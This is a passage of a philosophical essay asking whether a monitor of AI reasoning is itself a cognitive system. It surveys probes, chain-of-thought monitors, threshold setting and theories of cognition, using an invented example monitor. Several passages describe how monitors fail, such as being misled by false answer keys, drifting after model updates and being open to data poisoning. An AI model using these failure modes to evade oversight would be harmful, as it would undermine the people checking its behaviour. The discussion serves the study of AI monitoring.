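# Whether a monitor of AI cognition is itself a cognitive system, and what makes any system cognitive

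## What a monitor of AI cognition is, and what is being asked about it

A monitor of AI cognition is a system that takes in information about how an AI model is processing something, not just its final output, and judges that processing. The model being monitored is called the watched system, though a system can also monitor itself. Developers build monitors to catch misuse and faulty reasoning that a model's answers alone would not reveal. Most monitors are simple, but a monitor can keep a record of what it has read, check its past judgements, forecast what comes next and adjust itself after a mistake. Psychologists use much the same words to describe how people keep track of their own thinking, which raises the question of whether such a monitor is itself a cognitive system.

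The answer depends on what cognition is, and no account of cognition is generally accepted. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that the dispute over whether large language models (LLMs) have human-like capacities or merely match patterns stems from much older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The same dispute arises for monitors. Read strictly, the phrase "AI cognition" implies that AI systems have cognition, but engineers use it loosely for whatever processing happens between a model's input and its output.

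### Three kinds of monitor

The cheapest monitor to run is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a neural network's state at one layer and one point in its processing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The watched model produces one activation for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned set of weights, averages the results and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. The watched model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The best probes did about as well as LLM classifiers for less than a ten-thousandth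 of the cost, and the findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. A short harmful passage in a long prompt barely changes the average, so Kramár and colleagues also built probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens.

A language model can instead read what the watched model writes. Current models work through hard problems in a written chain of thought before they answer, and *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews the reasoning and tool use of OpenAI's own coding agents after their sessions end and passes suspicious cases to people. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found that a good part of what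 looked like checking an argument was checking whether two answers matched. The study gave eight LLM monitors 237 worked solutions to hard physics problems and asked each to find the first false step. The monitors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.637 without an answer key and 0.796 with one, where guessing gives 0.5. The gain came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and the key gave no detectable help when the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error. When the researchers falsely certified a solution's own wrong answer as correct, flagging fell by 66 percentage points.

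A language model can also be trained to put activations into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) copied activations out of a watched model, added them to the internal state of a second model at marked places in its prompt, and asked the second model questions in plain English. They had trained it on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether the original text was positive in tone or which words came next. One test, very different from these examples, used watched models that drop hints about a secret word but never state it. The second model named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls such systems activation verbalisers, a growing group that includes the method of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026),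 which the company has used to audit models before release.

Developers also combine monitors. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to an LLM. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone.

### Five functions on two levels

A bare probe or oracle does little more than produce judgements. The case for calling a monitor cognitive rests on five functions together. Monitoring is taking in information about a system's processing and producing a judgement about it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) defines memory, as applied to AI systems, as the ability to store and retrieve information over time. Evaluation compares the monitor's judgements with some standard, such as what later turned out to be true. Prediction estimates a state that the monitor has not yet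 observed. Self-correction changes the monitor's own settings in response to an evaluation.

All five definitions describe what a system does and leave open how it does it. Burnell and colleagues took the same approach deliberately because they wanted a measure that would fit any design. This approach is sensible for measuring abilities, but philosophers disagree about whether it is a fair way to decide what counts as cognitive.

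The standard picture in psychology of how such functions fit together comes from Nelson and Narens (1990). In *Metamemory*, they studied how people keep track of their own learning and remembering, and split the processes into two levels. The object level does the task. The meta level monitors and controls the object level using a model of it, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Monitoring carries information up to update the meta level's model, while control sends commands down to start, continue or stop what the object level is doing. Nelson and Narens compared the two to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Control needs monitoring because a command doesn't return any information about its effect.

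A student revising for an exam is an example of this loop. She sets herself a level of mastery, studies an item, judges how well she knows it, and moves on once she judges that she has reached that level. Her judgement may be badly wrong. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people who were told to study each item until they were sure of recalling it perfectly then recalled only 49%. Their mistaken judgement still determined when they stopped studying. For this reason, Nelson and Narens treat introspection as an imperfect instrument whose readings, right or wrong, change what a person does next.

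Psychologists call this monitoring and control of cognitive processes, usually one's own, metacognition. Nelson and Narens began with processes that everyone already counted as cognitive and sorted them into levels. Their scheme was not a test for whether a process is cognitive in the first place, so finding the same monitoring and control in a machine is not enough to show that the machine has metacognition, and therefore cognition. In *Metacognition*, Proust (2025) reports a related worry among psychologists and philosophers that if unconscious prediction and feedback were enough for metacognition, keeping one's balance would seem to qualify.

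### The example monitor

The monitor described below and its figures are invented, so that rival views of cognition can be compared on a single case. The monitor watches an AI model that works through long tasks step by step, and a few of the steps contain a fault.

At stage 1 the monitor reads a score from 0 to 1 at each step, where a higher score means that a fault is more likely, and raises an alarm above 0.80. It keeps no record. Stage 2 adds a log of every score and alarm. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 36 existing designs that store records of their own processing, some as symbolic traces of events and others as numerical measures of arousal. At stage 3 people or automatic tests establish afterwards which steps were faulty, and the monitor compares its alarms with those outcomes. The checks must also cover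 steps that raised no alarm, or the false-alarm rate can't be calculated. At stage 4 the monitor uses the log to predict the next score before it arrives. At stage 5 it adjusts its own threshold to keep false alarms under 2% of sound steps.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 steps are faulty. With the threshold at 0.80, the monitor flags 9 of the 10 faulty steps and 50 of the 990 sound ones. Because faults are so rare, 50 of the 59 alarms are false. The false-alarm rate is 50/990, or 5.1%, which is over the 2% limit, so the monitor raises its threshold a little, recounts from the log, and repeats this until the rate drops below 2%. At the new setting it flags 8 faulty steps and 15 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 15/990, or 1.5%. It now raises 35 fewer false alarms but misses one more fault, and the share of alarms that are genuine has risen from less than one in six to about one in three. Proust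 describes an old name for this kind of loop, test-operate-test-exit, which comes from a 1960 book by Miller, Galanter and Pribram. The system compares the current state with the desired one, acts on the difference, compares again, and stops when no difference remains.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that false-alarm rates per step make a monitor look better than it is, because people bear the consequences of false alarms by the task. If each sound step sets off a false alarm with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one false alarm in a task of *n* sound steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a task of 20 steps, the example monitor's adjustment lowers that probability from 64.5% to 26.3%, which is a real improvement but still far above 2%.

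A threshold that gave 1.5% false alarms on past steps does not guarantee 1.5% on future ones. In one of Gao's tests, on AI agents under attack from instructions planted in their tools' results, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms allowed between 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao also gives a formula for the number of sound cases needed to set a threshold. Staying within a 2% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 149 independent cases. The example monitor has 990 sound steps, but they are not independent, because steps from the same task resemble each other. At 20 steps per task, they come from only about 50 tasks.

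A monitor still needs something like stage 5. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates to a watched model shift the false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold, even when the probe still ranks bad prompts above good ones about as well as before. Resetting the threshold on a trusted set of harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target. Repairs estimated from live traffic were biased or open to data poisoning. So the monitor's self-correction is only as good as the outcomes it receives at stage 3. Those outcomes come from outside the monitor, as does the 2% target, which an engineer chose.

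The five functions say nothing about machinery, and two very different machines could perform them.

| Function | Counting version | Language-model version |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Computes a score as a weighted sum of numbers from the activation | Reads the step, writes out why it looks sound or faulty, then gives a score |
| Memory | Adds a row to a table | Saves the score together with the written reasons |
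| Evaluation | Tallies false alarms and misses | Rereads its log beside the checked outcomes and writes an account of its mistakes |
| Prediction | Averages the last few scores | Writes what the next step will probably look like, then gives a score |
| Self-correction | Raises the threshold by a fixed amount while the tally is over 2% | Argues in writing for a new threshold, then sets it |

Suppose both versions raise the same alarms on all 1,000 steps. Many people will feel that the language-model version has a better claim to be thinking. If they are right, the reason must lie in what happens inside the two versions, because their alarms are identical. The written reasons are weaker evidence of what happens inside than they seem. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their monitors a false answer key, the monitors began to flag sound solutions, and in 83% of the new cases they reported an error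 in the middle of the reasoning, where there was none.

Nelson and Narens call an arrangement "spylike" when one system has information about another but no control over it, like a time traveller who may not affect history. If the alarms simply go to a person, the example monitor has this relation to the watched system at every stage, including the last. The commands added at stage 5 run from the part of the monitor that sets the threshold to the part that raises alarms. They give the monitor two levels of its own, but no control over the watched system. If an alarm halted the watched system automatically, a second loop would run through both the monitor and the watched system.

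### What people disagree about

Three questions about the monitor are easy to confuse. The first is whether the monitor is cognitive by itself. The second is whether it is part of a larger cognitive system, perhaps one made up of the monitor and the model it watches. Even if it is, the monitor might still not be cognitive by itself, since a patch of visual cortex belongs to a cognitive system and few people would call the patch a cogniser. The third is whether the monitor is an agent. At stage 5 it appears to pursue a goal, and someone could accept that it does while denying that it thinks, or the reverse.

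Cognition, in the broadest sense, is acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing information. Agency is acting towards goals, though philosophers dispute what else it requires. Consciousness, in the sense that matters most to people who worry about machines, is having experiences. Nolte and colleagues, borrowing from the philosopher Ned Block, use spicy food to distinguish the experience of tasting it from the information that it is spicy, which a planner can use in deciding to add yoghurt. A machine could have the information without the experience, so finding that the monitor is cognitive, or an agent, would not settle whether it is conscious.

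The broad definition of cognition is one of several in use. *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) collects answers from eleven researchers invited by the journal *Current Biology*, and they disagree. Richard Byrne, a psychologist, gives the broad definition and adds that the processes need not be conscious. The counting version of the monitor probably meets his definition once it has a log to consult. Tim Bayne, a philosopher, requires concepts, which a thinker must be able to recombine and to use when the thing in question is absent. For example, anyone who can think "the lion wants to eat me" must also be able to think "I want to eat the lion". A table of scores provides nothing close to this ability. Lars Chittka, who is sceptical of claims about cognition in plants, requires processing that goes beyond a response to present input and can generate new information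 by combining what the animal learned on separate occasions. Nolte and colleagues define a cognitive system as one that draws on models of the things it deals with, and a metacognitive system as one that also draws on a model of itself to regulate itself. They allow statistics of a system's behaviour to serve as the self-model, so a running count of false alarms might qualify.

The same machine therefore counts as cognitive under some respectable definitions and not under others. A mark of the cognitive is a set of conditions that all cognitive processes or systems meet and nothing else does. With one, researchers could check whether the example monitor is cognitive instead of arguing about the word. It would also tell them which systems to study. According to *Why can't we say what cognition is* (Facchin, 2023), its advocates hope it would show which research traditions to pursue and which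 disciplines belong to cognitive science.

Three views offer conditions for a system to be cognitive, and on a fourth, there may be no such conditions. Functionalists hold that a system is cognitive if it has the right functions, whatever it is made of and whoever built it. Their best-known critics reply that a cognitive system needs meanings and reasons of its own, and a monitor may have only those that its designers and users assign to it. A third view, from biology, holds that only a living system, or at least one that must maintain the conditions of its own existence, can be cognitive. Finally, some philosophers think that "cognition" has no single definition, in which case the monitor may count as cognitive in one science but not in another.

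## The view that the right functions are enough

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's role makes it the kind of state it is. Its role consists of what normally causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with the system's other states. Pain, for example, is the state that injury normally causes and that leads to distress and efforts to get away. This description does not mention nerve cells, so a creature with a very different body could be in pain too. Likewise, anything that stores information about the past and supplies it to later decisions is a memory, whether it consists of synapses or rows in a table.

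If cognition consists of monitoring, memory, evaluation, prediction and self-correction, then any system that performs all five in the right arrangement is cognitive, including a monitor. The arrangement matters because five programs that ran side by side without using each other's results would not form a cognitive system. The log has to feed the evaluation, which has to feed the correction.

People already judge one another this way. They credit a friend with a good memory without inspecting her neurons. A functionalist asks anyone who denies a machine the same credit to say what the machine lacks and why that matters.

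### From feedback to belief

The oldest part of the case is a mechanical account of purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal return to the machine and restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. Many scientists had distrusted talk of purposes because a goal lies in the future, and the future can't cause what a machine does now. With feedback, the goal affects the machine in the present through the machine's measured distance from it.

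The idea grew out of weapons research. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to close the gap between their current state and a goal. By this standard, the example monitor at stage 1 is more like a gun that someone has aimed and fired, because it doesn't use its results to correct what it does. It acquires a purpose at stage 5, when its own false-alarm rate begins to limit its alarms.

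Having a purpose in this sense falls far short of having a mind. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the approach to mental states in general, using the idea of a machine table, which lists the output and next internal state for every combination of internal state and input. The table doesn't specify what the machine is made of. Putnam proposed that being in pain is being in a certain state of such a table, which would explain how people and octopuses could both feel pain despite their different nervous systems. His proposal differs from behaviourism, which defines mental states by behaviour alone, because two machines can behave alike and have different tables. Putnam later gave up the view, but many other philosophers kept it.

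Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, made a bolder claim in 1976: that a physical symbol system, a machine that stores, copies and changes structures of symbols, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. An ordinary computer has these means, but a particular program may use very few of them, so the claim does not imply that the counting version of the monitor is intelligent. It does rule out the objection that a computer is the wrong kind of thing to think.

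John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs even to simple thermostats. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. On this account, a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its one goal is for the room to be OK. It has no opinions about other matters, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

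McCarthy admitted that he chose the thermostat partly as a provocation, and that engineers can understand thermostats without talk of beliefs. But he set conditions for ascribing beliefs to a machine. The beliefs should change sensibly with what the machine observes and, together with its goals, account for what it does. Other things being equal, fewer beliefs are better, so he would ascribe none to a stone. He added in a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that complexity is not the main consideration, since cars are more complex than thermostats but it is hard to find any beliefs to ascribe to them.

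McCarthy's own central heating is a better comparison for the monitor. When the upstairs rooms grew too hot, he found that neither thermostat had a false belief. A controller had failed to shut off the hot water because a valve was stuck, and the system could not detect the failure. He wanted a controller that would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. The example monitor becomes something like this between stages 3 and 5. It finds out which of its alarms were right and, unlike the thermostat, forms beliefs about its own judgements, such as "I raise too many false alarms".

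If having beliefs requires so little, having a mind may be a matter of degree. In 2022 the biologist Michael Levin proposed a scale that ranks systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. To change what a clock does, someone has to alter its parts. A thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog responds to rewards, and a person can respond to reasons. The counting version belongs beside the thermostat, because an engineer can redirect it by replacing the 2% target with another number. The language-model version may belong higher up, since a written argument can change its judgment. Written text can also mislead it, as false answer keys misled the monitors in the study by Yeadon and colleagues.

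### Whether a good regulator needs a model

So far the case depends on what people find it natural or useful to say about machines. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) instead gives a theorem that seems to prove that regulation requires something like knowledge. If it does, the monitor at stage 5 must contain a model of whatever it regulates.

The theorem concerns a system that can be in several states, each with a fixed probability. For each state, the regulator has some probability of making each possible response, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure variation by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero when the same outcome occurs every time.

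Suppose that updates to the watched model leave its scores for sound steps running low, normal or high, each a third of the time. The monitor can choose a low, middle or high threshold. These invented figures give the false-alarm rate in each case:

| Scores for sound steps | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run low | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Run normal | 4% | 2% | 1% |
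| Run high | 8% | 4% | 2% |

A monitor that picks its threshold at random produces five different rates, with an entropy of 2.20 bits. One that always uses the middle threshold produces 1%, 2% and 4% equally often, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. One that matches its threshold to the scores produces 2% every time, so the entropy is zero.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes makes one response and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower their entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the responses made to a given state must lead to the same outcome, and the designer can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state,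 which Conant and Ashby call a model.

In the table, anyone who saw the monitor's threshold could tell how the scores were running. But if the middle threshold gave 2% in all three rows, the monitor could leave its threshold there permanently and still be optimal. Its response would count as a mapping from states even though every state led to the same response, and the threshold would no longer show how the scores were running. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object to the theorem for this reason in *General agents contain world models*. On the altered table, the monitor could also choose at random between the low and middle thresholds whenever the scores ran low, and do no worse. Conant and Ashby concede that optimal regulators of this kind are not models, and describe them as unnecessarily complex.

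The theorem therefore proves much less than its title implies. The mapping links a present state to a present response and contains no information about the next state. The regulator need not have learned the mapping, since an engineer could have wired it in. The theorem also assumes that information about the state reaches the regulator somehow. Entropy measures only how much the outcomes vary, so a monitor that kept its false alarms at a steady 8% would do as well as one that kept them at a steady 2%.

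Conant and Ashby's distinction between regulation by error and regulation by cause is more useful for judging the monitor. A centre in a cow's brain generates heat once the blood has cooled, which is regulation by error. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. This is regulation by cause. Regulation by error has to wait for the error, and Conant and Ashby consider it primitive. The monitor at stage 5 regulates by error, since it raises its threshold only after too many false alarms. If it received notice of each update to the watched model and reset its threshold beforehand, it would be regulating by cause.

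In 1976, Francis and Wonham published a stronger result in control engineering, the internal model principle. Suppose a controller must completely cancel a persistent disturbance, even when the details of the controlled system change slightly. Under the principle's assumptions, the controller must contain a part that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance. For a constant push, this part is an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors. The counting version's threshold is roughly an integrator, because it retains the effect of every past correction. It is a very limited model of the world, since it represents only the possibility that the scores have shifted by a constant amount.

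Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, wanted a theorem that covers every good regulator, including one that can't fully observe its environment. In their setup, an agent and an environment affect each other step by step, and a "good set" contains the joint states in which the agent is doing its job. The agent counts as a good regulator if the good set contains a group of joint states that the pair never leaves once it enters. An observer can then interpret the agent, in each of its internal states, as believing that the environment is in one of the states that occur with that internal state in the group.

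These attributed beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. After each action and observation, the new list includes every environment state that is possible given the old list and the observation. Suppose the good set is the three cells with a 2% rate in the original table, and the scores stay as they are. A monitor that stays at its high threshold then correctly "believes" that the scores run high.

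The theorem covers so many systems because the observer chooses what to treat as the agent, what the agent is trying to do and how it does it. Virgo and colleagues build on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and accept that another observer might attribute different ones. Some of the beliefs are also trivial. A doorstop holds doors open simply by being there, so by the theorem it has a belief about the door, but unlike a detective's beliefs, which change with every clue, this one never changes. Since even a doorstop can have a model on this account, the interesting thing about a monitor is how much its internal states change with what it detects.

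Richens and colleagues looked for a kind of model that an object as simple as a doorstop could not have. Their world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, some of them long sequences of sub-goals. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance by at most a fraction δ. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can recover a world model from its choices alone.

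The method resembles offering the agent a series of bets. To find out how often an action leads to a certain state, the experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It must take the action many times, and it succeeds either if the state follows at most *k* times or if it follows more than *k* times, but it has to commit to one of these at the outset. A competent agent picks the likelier one. The value of *k* at which its choice flips therefore reveals roughly how probable the state is. If the true probability is *P*, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

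√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event that happens half the time and an agent that always does as well as possible, the limit is 0.1 at 51 sub-goals and 0.05 at 201. Richens and colleagues also tried recovering models from agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, and showed that an agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

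Functionalists should welcome these results, because they connect what a system can do with what it must in some sense know, whatever its design. But the results barely apply to the example monitor, because it has a single goal and its alarms do not steer the watched system. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals one step ahead even if its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. The language model inside the other version may well be a capable agent elsewhere. If so, the theorem implies that it has a model of the environments where it is capable, but these need not include the inside of the watched system. Even for a general agent, the proof shows that its choices encode a world model but leaves open whether the agent uses that model to plan.

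### Machines that already have most of the functions

Engineers have been building these functions into machines for decades, mostly for practical reasons. In 2003 Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM set out a programme called autonomic computing, because large computer systems were becoming too complicated for people to tune by hand. The name comes from the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat without conscious effort. In their design, people choose the targets, and an "autonomic manager" monitors a component such as a database, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge throughout. If responses become too slow, for example, the manager might assign more machines to the work.

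Other researchers wanted machines that could reason about themselves. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, summarise a 2004 meeting held by the US military's research agency. They distinguish self-monitoring, which operating systems and insects already do, from explicit self-awareness, which requires a self-model that the system can communicate and use in its general reasoning. A self-aware swimming robot could review its last swim to improve the next one and take advice from a more experienced swimmer, neither of which a fish can do.

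Amir and colleagues also describe a "metacognitive loop" from the University of Maryland. A system with this loop detects when events differ from its expectations, assesses what went wrong and which remedies are available, and applies one or more of them. In one study, standard learning programs recovered slowly when the rewards suddenly changed, and adding even a minimal version of the loop helped them significantly.

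*Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) surveys recent systems, most of which use self-monitoring to correct their outputs. Very few use it as people do, to decide how much effort a problem deserves or whether to give up. Shakarian also reports that a poor error detector can be useful if it only triggers a closer look. In one system for mathematical problems, fewer than half of the detector's warnings were right, yet the system as a whole reached 87.7% accuracy.

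A search agent from 2026 comes closest to the example monitor. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two monitors to agents that answer difficult questions by searching repeatedly. The fast monitor checks every step and computes two measures of uncertainty. One is the entropy of the retrieved documents, grouped by meaning, which is high when the documents differ widely in meaning. The other is the agent's uncertainty about its next words as it reasons. The monitor has learned from past successful searches how uncertain the agent's reasoning usually is for a given level of uncertainty in the evidence. It flags any step more than two standard deviations from this expectation. It can therefore flag an agent for being too certain when the documents conflict or too uncertain when they agree.

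A flag starts the slow monitor, a language model with a memory drawn from 500 earlier searches. It retrieves the two most similar successes and the two most similar failures, judges whether the agent has made a mistake, and if so suggests a next step. On 100 questions that required searching a fixed collection of documents, the strongest agent's accuracy rose from 51% to 62%. It rose only to 53% when Sun and colleagues removed the memory, and to 57% when the fast monitor ignored the uncertainty of the evidence. The drop from 62% to 57% is only five questions, but both changes also lowered the accuracy of the two other agents tested. The monitors added 4% to the strongest agent's running time, compared with 12% for a critic that reviewed every step.

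For a functionalist, removing parts is the right kind of experiment because it shows whether each part affects what the system does. It is less clear whether these systems have all five functions.

| Function | Autonomic manager | Metacognitive loop | Search agent's monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Reads a component's performance | Notes departures from expectations | Measure uncertainty at every step |
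| Memory | Shared store of knowledge | Not a step in the loop | Past successes and failures |
| Evaluation | Compares the component with its targets | Assesses what went wrong | Judge the agent's steps |
| Prediction | Only in some designs | Relies on expectations | Estimate how uncertain the reasoning should be |
| Self-correction | Changes the component | Can change the system's own modules | Redirect the search and can add to their own memory |

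Evaluation is the weak point. An autonomic manager evaluates the component it manages, which is easier than checking its own judgements against outcomes. The search agent's monitors learned from searches with known results, but they don't receive the right answers in use. If they keep adding memories, they must label each one a success or a failure using their own judgements, so a mistaken flag can become a mistaken memory. Their alarm threshold also stays fixed. The example monitor does better at both labelling memories and setting its threshold because people or automatic tests supply it with outcomes.

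### Thermostats and lookup tables

One objection to functionalism is that it counts too many things as cognitive. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle calls McCarthy's claim about thermostats his favourite exaggerated claim for computers. He once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed three. Searle thought this answer was enough to show that something was wrong with the claim.

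McCarthy's answer was to ascribe mental qualities one at a time instead of bundling them into a single concept of mind. A thermostat can then have three beliefs without having much of a mind. A functionalist can also require all five functions. An ordinary thermostat fails that test because it keeps no record, never learns whether it was right and predicts nothing.

A stricter requirement only postpones the problem, though. The counting version of the monitor performs all five functions with a table, an average and a rule for raising a number, and a programmer could write it in an afternoon. Anyone who doubts that a thermostat is cognitive will probably doubt that this program is too. The names of the functions may also make the program sound more sophisticated than it is. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block points out that ordinary descriptions of behaviour already assume a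 mind behind it. The same motions could be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause. "Evaluation" is also a description of this kind. The counting version divides one number by another and compares the result with 2%, and calling this "evaluating its own performance" may assume what the functionalist has to prove.

The best reply for functionalists is to require that the functions affect more of what the system does. A person's memory of a mistake can affect what she does next, what she tells a colleague and how she would plan a different task, whereas the monitor's log affects one threshold. The theorem that general agents contain world models gives functionalists a principled reason to care about this breadth, because it links knowledge to competence at many goals. But functionalists who give this reply no longer hold that the five functions are enough, because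 they also require the functions to have broad enough effects, and nobody has said how broad that is.

A second objection is that a machine could behave just as a thinker would and still not think. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, so two systems could behave alike in every possible circumstance even if only one were intelligent. His best-known example is a machine whose programmers have written out every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins the way the current conversation has gone and produces the next line. It answers as an intelligent person would, but Block holds that it isn't intelligent, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

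The example monitor could have a double of the same kind: a table that lists the correct alarm, forecast and threshold for every possible history of scores and checked outcomes. Its outputs would match the counting version's on every run. If scores have two decimal places, there are 101 possible scores at each step, so a run of 1,000 steps has 101¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of scores, or about 10²⁰⁰⁴. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever build the table, but the objection requires only that it is conceivable.

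A functionalist can reply that the lookup table only seems to perform the functions. In the counting version, the tally of false alarms raises the threshold, so altering the tally by hand would move the threshold. The lookup table contains no tally, and changing one of its entries changes only that answer. Putnam's functionalism was always about internal states and their relations to one another, so the table is not a counterexample to it.

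This reply succeeds, but it rules out judging a monitor by its results alone. The lookup table can satisfy definitions that leave open how a system performs the five functions. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, tries to defend judging a system by its behaviour. He agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows this. His defence helps little with a monitor that outputs only numbers and alarms. Milder cases than Block's occur in practice, such as the monitors in the study by Yeadon and colleagues that often compared answers instead of checking arguments.

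### The verdict on the example monitor

At stage 1, a functionalist should say that the monitor is not a cognitive system. It takes in scores and puts out alarms. McCarthy might grant it two beliefs, that a step is faulty and that a step is sound, but it lacks even the feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues required for a purpose.

If a state is what it is because of what it does, the log added at stage 2 is not yet a memory, because nothing reads it. It becomes one at stage 3, when the monitor uses it to compare past alarms with outcomes. The monitor then has information about the quality of its own judgements but does not use it.

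The forecast at stage 4 has the same problem, and stage 5 does not fix it. The monitor sets its threshold from its count of false alarms and does not use the forecast, so a strict functionalist would count only four working functions. One fix, based on the search agent's fast monitor, is for the example monitor to also raise an alarm whenever a score falls far from its forecast, so that the forecast affects what it does. With that change, anyone who holds that the five functions are enough should call the monitor cognitive, though only at the bottom of Levin's scale and only within its one narrow task. A functionalist who also requires breadth should still not call it cognitive.

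Whether the two versions get the same verdict depends on how detailed the description of their roles is. If the description is as broad as the five functions, the versions have the same roles and get the same verdict. A more detailed description can distinguish them. The language-model version describes its own mistakes in a form that general reasoning could use and that it could pass on to someone else, which brings it closer to what Amir and colleagues call explicit self-awareness. Matching alarms on 1,000 steps don't show that the versions would also agree about a kind of fault that was new to both.

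But the written account counts in the language-model version's favour only if it affects what the monitor does. An engineer could check by deleting or altering the account just before the monitor sets its next threshold. If these changes never affected the threshold, the language-model version would be doing the same job as the counting version using much more computation.

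## The view that cognition needs meanings and reasons of its own

Even if the language-model version's account of its mistakes does affect its next threshold, a critic can still ask why it counts as an account of mistakes and not just a string of characters that changes a number. If it counts only because the monitor's builders read it that way, the critic will conclude that the builders are doing the thinking.

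These critics think a cognitive system needs more than the right functions. Its states must have meaning that does not depend on anyone else, and some philosophers add that the system must act for reasons of its own.

### Borrowed meaning

The content of a state is what it means or is about. Marks on paper have derived content, because they mean something only through people's conventions. In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) argue that cognitive processes must involve content that is not derived. They point out that a state of a person's brain can be part of her thought that the cat is on the mat without any convention making it so. They used this condition to deny that a forgetful man's notebook could literally be part of his memory, but the condition applies equally to a monitor's log.

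A row in the counting version's log might read "412, 0.91, 1, 0", meaning that at step 412 the score was 0.91, the monitor raised an alarm, and the later check found no fault. The final 0 means "no fault" because an engineer gave it that meaning. If a bakery ran the same program on scores from a camera above a conveyor belt, an identical row would mean that the machine had rejected a good biscuit.

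Adams and Aizawa don't require a cognitive system to be conscious, and they allow that some elements of thought may lack content of their own, as punctuation marks do. They think cognition happens almost entirely in brains but doesn't have to, so a machine could qualify.

Dennett has at times suggested that a system has beliefs only because someone else takes the intentional stance towards it, which would make all content depend on interpreters. Adams and Aizawa reply that if Mike's thoughts have content only because Ike interprets him, then something must also give Ike's thoughts their content. If that is a third interpreter, the third interpreter's thoughts need the same explanation. And if Ike relies on some real property of Mike, then Mike's thoughts have content independently of Ike's interpretation.

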